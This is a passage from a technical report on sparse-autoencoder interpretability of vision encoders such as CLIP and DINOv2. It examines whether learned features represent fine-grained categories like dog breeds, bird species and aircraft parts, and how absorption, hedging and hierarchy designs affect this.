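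Fry then spent less than a day trying to name the features with text. He mapped each feature's encoder vector into CLIP's shared image-text space and looked for the closest caption of the form "A photo of a" followed by an ImageNet label. The closest labels didn't explain the features, and decoder directions did no better. Rao and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, got useful names from a similar comparison, but their SAE used CLIP's final image vectors, which are already in the shared space. Fry's features came from a layer inside the model, which may be why his attempt failed.

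It was harder to explain why inserting the SAE into CLIP lowered the contrastive loss on ImageNet photographs and label captions. Fry measured this loss with later layers receiving the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vectors. One reader suggested that CLIP's vectors contain information that is useful for its much larger training collection but not for ImageNet, and that an SAE trained only on ImageNet would filter this information out. Fry agreed and added that the vectors for the 118 dog breeds and 18 primates are probably very close together, so random reconstruction errors would push them apart.

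Nobody tested either explanation, but the filtering one seems more plausible. Random errors contain no information about the breed, so they can't systematically move images of beagles towards the beagle caption. At most, they could lower the loss by making CLIP less confident when it is wrong. Either way, an average loss over all ImageNet classes is weak evidence that the SAE preserved breeds.

### Previewing what a feature adds

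In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on a large CLIP model's final image vectors for 1.4 million ImageNet images and published the features as a public library. The SAE explained 88% of the variance. Only about 58,000 of its 163,840 features (35%) were ever active. The library includes features for dog breeds such as the golden retriever, and for American robins, times of day and pairs of things. Many of the most active features represent image borders, compression artefacts or slight differences in light.

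Daujotas used Kandinsky 2.2, a model that generates images from CLIP vectors, to preview what a feature adds to the vector. Starting from the vector for a standard template, Daujotas set one feature to 7.5 times its maximum activation in the dataset, added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and had Kandinsky draw the result. A human rater judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 previews clearly showed the change. Daujotas then gave the previews and some top images to Gemini, Google's language model, which wrote a label for each feature. A reviewer rated 63% of 200 labels as good or great.

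This tests the decoder direction. It would expose the imaginary beagle feature, which detects beagles but adds only "hound", if Kandinsky drew a generic hound. But Kandinsky has to fill in every detail that the vector leaves open. If a feature adds only "retriever", Kandinsky may still draw a golden retriever because it was trained on many pictures of them. An activation of 7.5 times the maximum also never occurs in a real photograph. A clear preview of one breed is therefore good evidence that the feature adds a dog, but weaker evidence that it adds that breed.

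Daujotas planned to make the labels more precise by asking the language model to distinguish between features with similar directions, which would be the right comparison for breeds. Images in the library often activate many features that appear to represent the same concept, which may be a case of feature splitting.

### Bird groups and plumage

If photographs are labelled by species, we can count how often a feature is active on each species instead of looking only at the images that activate it most strongly. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Interpretability* for two features of an SAE trained on CLIP's class tokens. They used about 30 photographs of each species in CUB, a collection that covers 200 bird species.

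Their feature 511 was active on 97% of Western gulls, 90% of California gulls and 83% of herring gulls, and almost never on warblers or hummingbirds. Its top images show birds with grey upper parts and white underparts. It is not specific to gulls, since it was also active on 77% of mallards, 53% of horned puffins and 40% of white pelicans. Mallards don't have a gull's colours, but people usually photograph all these birds on or near water, so the feature may respond partly to the setting.

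Feature 3067 is even less clear. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpreted it as an attribute that unrelated species share, a white throat with a dark area around the eyes. However, four of its top five species are kingfishers:

| Species | Photographs that activate feature 3067 |
|---|---|
| Ringed kingfisher | 60% |
| White-breasted kingfisher | 40% |
| Belted kingfisher | 30% |
| Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23% |
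| Green kingfisher | 17% |

A white-throat feature should be active on most birds with white throats, but this one is active on no more than 60% of the birds in any species. It was also active on 13% of pelagic cormorants, which have dark throats. A kingfisher feature that misses many kingfishers would fit these counts about as well.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe a more convincing attribute feature. They trained an SAE on CLIP's patch tokens, selected the wing of a blue jay in an image and looked up the features most active there. The images that most activated one of these features showed blue feathers. When they reduced that feature, the prediction of a bird classifier built on CLIP changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This is consistent with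 a feature for blue feathers, although reducing a feature that identifies blue jays might have had the same result.

### Aircraft parts

Aircraft are useful for studying part features because they have standard parts with clear names. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used the 10,000 photographs in FGVC-Aircraft, cropped to show mainly the aircraft. The labels were 70 aircraft families, such as the Boeing 737. Families are similar enough to be hard to tell apart, but coarser than variants such as the 737-800.

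The model was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network trained without captions, first on ImageNet and then on the aircraft photographs. It classified 92.2% of the test photographs correctly. Its final stage represents an image as a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each with 768 numbers. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these vectors, and its reconstructions explained 99.8% of the variance.

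For each feature, Sharma collected the 50 grid positions in the test photographs where that feature was most active. After looking at the 100 features with the strongest activations, Sharma chose eight for further tests because they were easy to interpret and different from each other, so they are not a random sample. The table gives the most common aircraft family among each feature's top 50 positions and the results of two tests explained below.

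| Feature | Main pattern | Most common family | Predictions changed by blurring | Drop in correct score when feature is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1420 | Flap track fairings (covers under the wing) | A330, 36% | 54% | 0.012 |
| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 38% | 0.081 |
| 2545 | Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4% | 0.073 |
| 2817 | Rear landing gear struts | Dash 8, 100% | 24% | 0.151 |
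| 3807 | Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 16% | 0.038 |
| 3822 | Struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 6% | 0.121 |
| 3892 | Areas near wings and engines | Boeing 747, 100% | 22% | 0.237 |
| 6392 | Windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 12% | 0.074 |

None of the eight features is perfectly monosemantic. The fairing feature is also active on parts of the fuselage, the warplane cockpit feature on some noses, and the 737 landing gear feature on engines. Sharma calls the names approximate.

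Several features combine a part with a specific type or a group of types. One feature responds to the windows of business jets and another to the windows of airliners, so neither is a general window feature. All 50 top positions for feature 2545 are on Boeing 737s, and most show landing gear. It could be a landing gear feature that is strongest on 737s, a 737 feature that activates near the wheels, or a feature for the landing gear of 737s specifically. Telling these apart would require measuring its activation on the landing gear of other airliners and on other parts of 737s.

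Sharma blurred parts of images to test whether the classifier relies on the regions where a feature is active. Blurring the most active position changed only 1.5% of predictions, compared with 0.5% for a random position. Blurring a square of 3 by 3 positions around it changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random square. It also lowered the correct class's score (before conversion to a probability) by 4.5 on average, compared with 1.1 for a random square. The random square is a fairly weak control because it can land on sky or runway, where blurring should matter less than on any part of the aircraft.

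In the suppression test, Sharma set one feature to zero at all 49 positions and compared the classifier's output with its output from the unmodified reconstruction. The score for the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average, about 2% of the drop from blurring, and no predictions changed. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected features do contribute a little.

The large difference between the tests makes sense because blurring a square removes everything the model could detect in up to 9 of the 49 positions, while suppression removes only one feature. Sharma suggests that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many features and positions. The fairing feature is the clearest example. Blurring around it changed more than half of the predictions, the highest share of the eight, yet suppressing it had the smallest effect. It therefore marks an important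 region but is itself almost unnecessary for the classification.

These results come from one SAE on one layer of one small vision-only model. CLIP or a larger encoder could store aircraft parts quite differently.

### Insect parts and species

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) turned part features into written descriptions of insects. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on DINOv2's vectors for BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of specimen photographs. One feature responds to wings and another to antennae.

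DINOv2 was chosen over CLIP because it separated species better in a preliminary test with 1,000 species. When each test photograph was given the species of its nearest neighbours, the result was correct 41% of the time with DINOv2's vectors and 25% of the time with those of a CLIP model of similar size. CLIP's vectors would therefore have given an SAE less species information.

The method looks for features that are more common in a species than in its genus, the group of closely related species to which it belongs. Let $C_s(k)$ be the number of photographs of species $s$ on which feature $k$ has an activation above 0.9. The feature's share of the species' strong activations is

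$$f_s(k) = \frac{C_s(k)}{\sum_{k'} C_s(k')} ,$$

and $f_g(k)$ is the same share for the whole genus. A feature passes if both shares are above a threshold and $f_s(k) > f_g(k)$. Pahuja and colleagues then draw a box around the region where the feature is active, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes what three such boxes have in common. They produced about 80,800 descriptions for 19,100 photographs of 736 species.

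A feature can pass this filter without being an identity feature. With a threshold of 0.3%, a wing feature passes if its share is 0.5% in the species and 0.4% in the genus, even though it is active on the wings of both. The descriptions reflect this. For two species of spider, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, the method produced the same description, of a thin, elongated, light brown, segmented leg. It is accurate but would fit many other species.

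Features that respond to background context can also pass the selection. For the fly *Diplonevra nitidula*, the selected boxes contained only background. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly found no body part, but a smaller version of Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini both described a wing. If either had written the labels, the collection would have included a context feature labeled as a wing. GPT-5 mini made this error even though its descriptions had the highest average rating of the three models.

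On average, the descriptions scored 3.91 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.15 when the same language model was given whole photographs without boxes. The researchers rated the descriptions themselves, and rated only 30 for each version of the method. Pahuja and colleagues also used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, a CLIP-style model for biology. Its accuracy on a separate collection of insect photographs rose from 34.8% to 39.9%, but training with the species names alone raised it to 39.6%.

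### Local detail or the whole image

A feature that is always active on dogs may respond to the whole animal or just to its fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this the feature's information scope. They measure it by checking whether the feature stays in the same place when its surroundings change slightly.

The procedure takes the five images that activate a feature most. From each, it cuts two overlapping crops, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their positions and surroundings differ. The SAE gives a map of the feature's activation in each crop, and both maps are scaled so that they sum to 1. The earth mover's distance (EMD) between the maps is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, where moving all the activation by one patch counts as 1. The contextual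 dependency score of feature $j$ is

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big) ,$$

where $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two maps for image $m$ and $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap.

CLIP ViT-L/14 divides an image into 16 by 16 patches, so the overlap is 15 by 15 and $D$ is about 21.2. Ro and colleagues set the boundary at 0.20 for this model, so a feature counts as global if its activation moves by more than about 4.2 patches on average when the crop moves by one. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, 27,887 were local and 4,881 were global. The local features they show are active on specific objects or attributes, and their top images are consistent. The global features are more diffuse, and their top images often have less in common.

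To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group at a time from the patch tokens and trained a simple ImageNet classifier on what remained. For the smallest CLIP model, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 64.9% without the local features and rose slightly to 75.5% without the global ones. For ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.3% without the local features and again rose slightly without the global ones. For a version of ViT-L/14 for larger images, removing either group improved accuracy. In DINOv2 and two other families of encoder, removing local features reduced accuracy and removing global features improved it. These figures cover all 1,000 classes, so we can't tell from them which group matters more for breeds.

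A low score also doesn't prove that a feature relies on local detail. Because of attention, a patch on a dog's face can hold evidence from the whole dog. If the feature appears there in both crops, it counts as local, even if it also depends on the ears, legs and coat. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found such features in CLIP by tracing which parts of the image cause a feature to activate. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on the eyes and nose, so they describe it as a "roaring face". A beagle feature that is strongest on the ears may similarly depend on the rest of the beagle.

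### What top-activating images can and cannot show

A feature's top images are more useful for ruling out a name for the feature than for confirming one. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that was active on several pictures of Brazil, but its top images in ImageNet were lamps, so they rejected "Brazil" as its meaning. If a feature's top 16 images show ten breeds of terrier, it isn't an identity feature for any of them. If the top images are all Border terriers but some show only the face, the feature doesn't need a tail to activate. If the images come from many photographers and settings, the feature is less likely to be responding to a watermark or lawn.

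However, if the 16 photographs that activate a feature most strongly all show one breed, that is weak evidence that the feature represents only that breed. Suppose a feature's activations for each of the 26 breeds in ImageNet's terrier group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 5 for Border terriers and 3 for every other breed. With 1,300 photographs of each breed, the 16 strongest activations would all be above about 7.25. On average, only about 0.3 of those 16 photographs would show another breed, so all 16 would usually show Border terriers. Yet the feature would be active on more than 99% of the photographs of every terrier breed.

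Top images are also limited to what is in the collection. Fry noticed many ambulances among the top images for his Italy feature and many bridges among those for his Harry Potter feature, which he attributed to the choice of photographs in ImageNet. If every Border terrier in a collection has a wiry tan coat and no other animal does, a coat feature and a breed feature will have the same top images, no matter how many one looks at. Highlighting the active region may not help either. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Activation to Intervention* that neither top images nor highlighted regions are enough to interpret a feature for fine-grained categories.

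The four kinds of feature differ in how they respond to images that are *not* at the top. For a feature with only Border terriers among its top images, these are the comparisons that would separate them:

| Kind of feature | Should also be active on | Should be inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: Border terrier | Border terriers in unusual poses and places | Norfolk terriers and other similar breeds |
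| Group: terriers | Most other terriers | Spaniels and hounds |
| Part or attribute: wiry tan coat | Other animals with such a coat | Border terriers whose coat is hidden or dyed |
| Context: a kennel's watermark | Other photographs with the watermark | Border terriers without it |

Real features may not fit neatly into one row. For example, if Sharma's feature 2545 really represents the landing gear of 737s, it would be inactive on other airliners' landing gear and on the tail of a 737.

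## Does each breed get its own feature?

An SAE with 6,144 features has room for a general "dog" feature and one for each of ImageNet's 118 breeds. However, only a limited number of features can be active on each photograph, and a photograph of a beagle uses two of them if it activates both "dog" and "beagle". The SAE can use just one if its "beagle" feature also represents "dog". The "dog" feature then stays inactive on beagles, even though every beagle is a dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

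### Why "dog" can be inactive on beagles

Suppose that all dogs share a direction $d$ of length 1, and that beagles also have a direction $b$ of length 1, at right angles to $d$. A beagle's vector is then $x = d + b$, and the vector of a dog of no particular breed is $d$. An SAE with one feature for each direction rebuilds the beagle as

$$x = 1\cdot d + 1\cdot b ,$$

with two active features whose activations sum to 2. But the decoder direction of the "beagle" feature can instead point along the sum of the two:

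$$x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d+b}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Now one feature is active, with an activation of about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the vector exactly, so they differ only in sparsity. The second version lowers the L1 penalty by 29%, and in a TopK SAE it frees one of the $K$ places.

For this to work, the "dog" feature must be off on beagles, or the SAE would add $d$ twice. An encoder pattern of $d - b$ achieves this because it gives 1 on a plain dog and $1 - 1 = 0$ on a beagle. The "beagle" feature can use the pattern $\sqrt{2}\,b$, which gives 0 on a plain dog and 1.41 on a beagle. It therefore detects only $b$, the part specific to beagles, but adds the full beagle vector $d + b$ to the reconstruction. This mismatch between encoder and decoder is a typical sign of absorption.

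An SAE can also absorb a feature partially. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a range of solutions in which the encoder pattern for "dog" is $d - \delta b$ and the decoder direction for "beagle" is proportional to $b + \delta d$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Every value of $\delta$ gives a perfect reconstruction. If decoder directions have length 1, the activations on a beagle sum to

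$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2} ,$$

which is 2 at $\delta = 0$, 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty, so training can drift into it gradually. However, this calculation compares only solutions within one family. As Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs anything.

Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption happens in training. They generated vectors from four orthogonal directions and trained a four-feature SAE on them. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with another, as a beagle direction would occur only with a dog direction, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two directions.

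They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this feature to zero made the model much less sure of the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component before setting the feature to zero, there was almost no change, so that component had caused most of the effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. All of these SAEs were for language models, and the task was always to identify first letters.

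### What happens with a full set of breeds

If an SAE has a feature for each of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds and each one absorbs the dog direction, the "dog" feature would rarely be active on ImageNet. It might still be active on mixed breeds, cartoon dogs and dogs seen from behind. In the extreme case, it would never be active, and the SAE could learn a different feature in its place. The vision model could therefore have a general representation of dogs even if the SAE has no "dog" feature.

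The "dog" feature can also be weak without being off. A distant beagle whose breed is hard to see might have the vector $d + 0.2b$. Under the absorbing solution, the "dog" feature's activation is then $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and the "beagle" feature's is 0.28. As the beagle comes closer and its breed becomes clearer, the "dog" feature gets weaker, which is the opposite of what its name suggests.

Giving $d$ and $b$ equal lengths may overstate how much absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for real breeds. With the proportions used earlier in this report, a shared part of length 10 and a breed part of length 1, one combined feature lowers the sum of activations only from 11 to 10.05. But absorption can still determine whether the SAE represents the breed at all. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 5$, a separate feature for the breed part can't lower the loss, because the part is shorter than $\lambda/2$.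 A beagle feature lowers the loss only if it also absorbs the shared dog part. The lowest loss on a beagle is 44.75 with only a "dog" feature and 44.0 with one combined feature for the whole beagle.

The combined feature would be very sensitive to noise in the breed part, because its encoder has to turn a breed part of length 1 into an activation of about 7.5. Its decoder direction would also have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of other breed features built the same way. Two such features could separate beagles from foxhounds well on real photographs, yet look like duplicates to anyone who compared only their decoder directions.

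### Splitting and hedging

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues describe a "starts with L" feature that splits into one for upper-case L and one for lower-case L. A "dog" feature might similarly split into "terrier", "hound" and "spaniel". Chanin and colleagues regard splitting as fairly harmless because you can still find the narrower features and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the "dog" feature remains in the dictionary and its top-activating images all still show dogs.

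A third effect, feature hedging, occurs when an SAE has too few features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that such an SAE mixes correlated concepts, because rebuilding two concepts imperfectly reduces the squared error more than rebuilding one perfectly.

| Effect | What happens to "dog" | Main cause | In a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Narrower features such as "terrier" and "hound" replace it | More features are available | Increases |
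| Absorption | It remains but is inactive on some breeds | Pressure to keep few features active | Increases |
| Hedging | It also contains part of the commonest breeds | Too few features to rebuild each concept | Decreases |

To see how much hedging to expect, suppose an SAE has a single feature for all dogs, and a share $q$ of the dogs in its training images are golden retrievers, which have their own direction $g$. If the feature uses the same pattern for encoding and decoding, the direction with the lowest squared error is proportional to $d + t g$, where $t$ is the positive solution of

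$$q t^2 + (1-q)\,t - q = 0 .$$

If one dog in five is a golden retriever, $t$ is 0.24. This agrees with a small experiment in *Feature Hedging*, where the narrower concept accompanied the broader one 20% of the time and the SAE's only feature contained about a quarter as much of the narrower concept as of the broader one. If all 118 breeds are equally common, each contributes less than 1%, so hedging should matter little for a general dog feature trained on ImageNet. Web photographs contain far more of some breeds than others, and a dog feature trained on them would be biased towards the more common breeds.

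In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never disappeared. Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionary sizes, have the same trade-off because their first level acts as a very small SAE. Chanin and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss. When each level's weight was about 0.75 times that of the next larger level, the SAE did better on several language-model tests than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE.

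A large dictionary can also contain many narrow features even when the data has no narrow concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with only two groups, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Finding several beagle features in an SAE therefore doesn't show that the vision model distinguishes several kinds of beagle.

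The reverse question is when one shared feature would be cheaper than separate features for each breed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived a threshold for this, although they use the word "absorption" for the case in which the general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose $k$ specific concepts are present at once, each with its own part of length $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. One shared feature is cheaper if

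$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for a photograph with two breeds and infinite for a photograph with one dog, where $k = 1$. A "dog" feature and a "beagle" feature that includes the dog each use one active unit, but only the "beagle" feature reconstructs the breed. The formula therefore favours one feature per breed in photographs of single dogs, if the dictionary is large enough. It assumes the features already exist, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

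### Groups of classes in DINOv2

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for general features by comparing SAE features with the WordNet hierarchy behind ImageNet's class names. They trained 40 SAEs with 12,288 features each, one on the class token at each layer of a large DINOv2 model.

For each feature $k$, let $C_k$ be the set of ImageNet classes on which it is active. The lowest common hypernym $h_k$ is the smallest WordNet group that contains all of them, and $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that group. The two measures are

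$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{c \in C_k}\text{dist}(c, h_k), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|} ,$$

where $\text{dist}(c, h_k)$ is the number of steps from class $c$ up to the group. Height measures how general the group is, and coverage is the share of the group's classes that activate the feature.

A feature that is active on Pembroke and Cardigan corgis has a height of 1, because their smallest common group, "corgi", is one step above both. Its coverage is 2/2, or 100%, because ImageNet has no other corgis. If the feature is also active on red foxes, which have a similar coat and pointed ears, the smallest group that contains all three classes is "canine", which has about 130 classes in ImageNet. The height rises to $(3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.67$ and the coverage falls to 3/130, or about 2%. These scores make the feature look almost meaningless, even though red foxes are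 its only exception. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can penalize a feature too heavily for a single exception.

Coverage can also be too lenient. A "dog" feature that is inactive on beagles but active on the other 117 breeds has a coverage of 99%, so the absorption of one breed barely lowers the score. A feature that is active on only one class always has a coverage of 100%, even if it misses most photographs of that class.

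At layer 24, most features were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception was active on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, a coverage of 11.9%. At layer 36, 90 features were active on more than one class and had full coverage. Their groups included sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. This is good evidence that some general features remain active across a whole group in DINOv2, but these 90 are less than 1% of the dictionary, and full coverage is much easier for small groups. A "whale" feature needs to be active on only two ImageNet classes, the grey whale and the killer whale, whereas a "dog" feature would need to be active on all 118 breeds.

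### Six designs compared

General and specific features can exist in the same SAE without working together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, therefore set out what a hierarchy of features should do on individual images. They call the more general feature the parent, the more specific one the child, and children of the same parent siblings. Applied to dogs, their requirements are:

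| Requirement | What it means for "dog" and its breeds |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | The images that activate each feature share a recognisable concept |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The images for "dog" are more varied than those for "beagle" |
| Sibling similarity | "Beagle", "poodle" and the other children have similar images |
| Activation implication | "Dog" is active whenever "beagle" is |
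| Activation dominance | When both are active, "dog" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "dog" is active, at least one breed feature usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | "Dog" is stronger when the strongest breed feature is stronger |

The absorbing solution violates activation implication. With the distant beagle, both features are active, but "dog" weakens as the beagle becomes clearer, which violates conditional correlation. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

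The researchers compared six designs with about 6,144 features each. Four appeared earlier in this report: TopK, the two kinds of Matryoshka SAE and matching pursuit. The fifth, EWG-SAE, divides the dictionary into fixed groups with different sparsity weights. The sixth, H-SAE, builds the hierarchy into its design, with 361 general features that each have 16 specific ones. They trained all six on CC3M images, using the image vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 and the patch vectors inside Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that processes images and text.

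Only H-SAE specifies which features are parents and children. For the others, Grandien and colleagues drew an arrow from one feature to another if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases where the second was, giving stronger activations more weight. They then removed small families, features with hundreds of children, and arrows that skipped a level. The table shows the averages for CLIP over three training runs, with the most general features at level 1.

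| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |

Most designs produced two levels of features, with at most a few deeper ones. Two levels would be enough for "dog" and "beagle", but not for "hound" in between. Even in an ordinary TopK SAE, parent features were more general than their children, and siblings were active on similar images. But parents were seldom active together with any of their children, and their activation strengths were only weakly related.

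The design with nested dictionary sizes reduced absorption, but its features were mostly abstract, and its child features were about equally likely to be more general or more specific than their parents. H-SAE's parent and child features were less related in meaning. For example, one parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no clear connection to either. A fixed tree therefore ensures that features are active together, but not that they represent related concepts.

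The trained matching pursuit SAE had no consistent pairs of general and specific features in CLIP. This is surprising because in the earlier example, the method picked "dog" first and "beagle breed" second, the kind of pair that would produce an arrow. Grandien and colleagues think that subtracting each feature's contribution before picking the next makes similar features less likely to be active together. For Gemma-4, the SAE produced a single family in two of the three runs.

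Zaigrajew and colleagues' nested-sparsity design produced by far the deepest hierarchy, and its child features were active with their parents more often. But about 1,700 of its features overlapped with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one, so many of these may be near-duplicates instead of finer concepts. The images became clearly more specific only between levels 1 and 2. A chain of five features could therefore end in three nearly identical beagle features.

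Soft absorption affected all the designs. The average correlation between parents and their strongest children was above zero, but every design had many families with a negative correlation. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not solve soft absorption. Results were similar for the three encoders, although DINOv2 gave smaller hierarchies, with 833 features for TopK instead of 2,120. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how SAEs are trained rather than from the encoders.

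These figures probably understate ordinary absorption. The method draws an arrow only if the parent is active in at least 90% of the relevant cases. If "dog" is inactive on most beagles, the method draws no arrow between the "dog" and "beagle" features, so the pair is left out of the hierarchy and doesn't lower its scores.

### Birds, angels and pools

Some of the families mix narrower categories with concepts that are related in other ways. In the nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a bird feature with many types of bird below it, as well as a child feature for angels, probably because angels have wings and feathers. The chicken feature has its own children for roosters and hens, which are kinds of chicken, and for eggs, which are not.

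Another parent feature represents "pool", and its children respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The billiards feature has two children of its own. Swimming pools and billiard tables look very different, but captions use the same word for both. A breed hierarchy in CLIP could contain similar mistakes. A feature for boxers might include both the dogs and the athletes.

Other families have no clear meaning. One parent responds mostly to birds in the sky, but its automatic name is "asheville", a city in North Carolina, and its children include features for the moon and for plants. An arrow between two features shows only that they tend to be active together. If nearly every leash in a collection of images is attached to a dog, "leash" can become a child of "dog" alongside the breeds.

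### Stricter tests for parents and children

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in language models. One feature responded to times, such as "today" and "morning". Judged by activation alone, its children included a feature for political words such as "Republican", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words. Another feature was active on 20% of all words and appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features.

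They therefore added a second condition, which is that the parent must help to rebuild the child's concept. Let $c$ be the direction of that concept, estimated by training a simple linear classifier to predict when the child is active. The score is

$$S = \min\big(c \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; c \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big) ,$$

where $d_{\text{child}}$ and $d_{\text{parent}}$ are the decoder directions.

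For example, suppose that $c = (d+b)/\sqrt{2}$ for beagles. If "dog" and "beagle" have separate directions $d$ and $b$, both have a product of 0.71 with $c$, so the pair passes. If "beagle" has absorbed "dog", the products are 1 for "beagle" and 0.71 for "dog". The pair still passes this condition but fails the activation condition, because "dog" is inactive on beagles. An unrelated parent fails because its direction has a product near zero with $c$. But the test may not exclude the leash. If leashes appear only with dogs, their vectors do contain the dog direction, and the classifier may include that direction in $c$.

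Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each level of the tree has to improve the reconstruction from the levels above it. The method also moves unused children to other parents during training. In language models, it found many more coherent pairs than earlier designs and did about as well on other tests. For dogs, it would guarantee that "dog" is active whenever one of its breed features is. But if "dog" isn't active on a photograph of a beagle, "beagle" can't be either. Cao and colleagues didn't test the method on vision models.

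### Breeds as regions

Directions alone don't explain why some breeds may need more than one feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples and compares it with the set of inputs that activate a feature. In these terms, splitting divides the set for "dog" into several sets that barely overlap, while absorption leaves some beagles outside the set of inputs that activate the "dog" feature.

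In an SAE with ReLU, a feature is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that one such feature can separate a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary can put all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. The three schnauzer breeds show how a concept can fail this condition. Suppose their vectors differ only along one direction, which represents size. A feature active above some size can pick out giant schnauzers, and one active below some size can pick out miniatures. No single feature can pick out standard schnauzers, because their vectors lie between those of the other two breeds. Identifying them takes two features, one for "larger than miniature" and one for "smaller than giant", which are both active only for the standard breed.

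Real breeds differ in many directions, which makes it easier to find a boundary for each. But the example shows that a breed can be fully recognisable from an SAE's features without having a feature of its own. Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary can't always solve this, especially when a specific concept has to be separated from the rest of a more general one.

They tested the idea on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, using vectors from DINOv3. In one ReLU SAE, the best single feature for tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.45. Counting an image as a tench only when five features were active together raised this to 0.77. Across the ten image classes and five classes of text reviews, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from a combination of features. However, when they included TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single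 TopK feature. Whether a TopK feature is active also depends on the values of the other features, so its boundary doesn't have to be flat. Imagenette has only one dog breed, the English springer, so these results don't show how many features similar breeds need.

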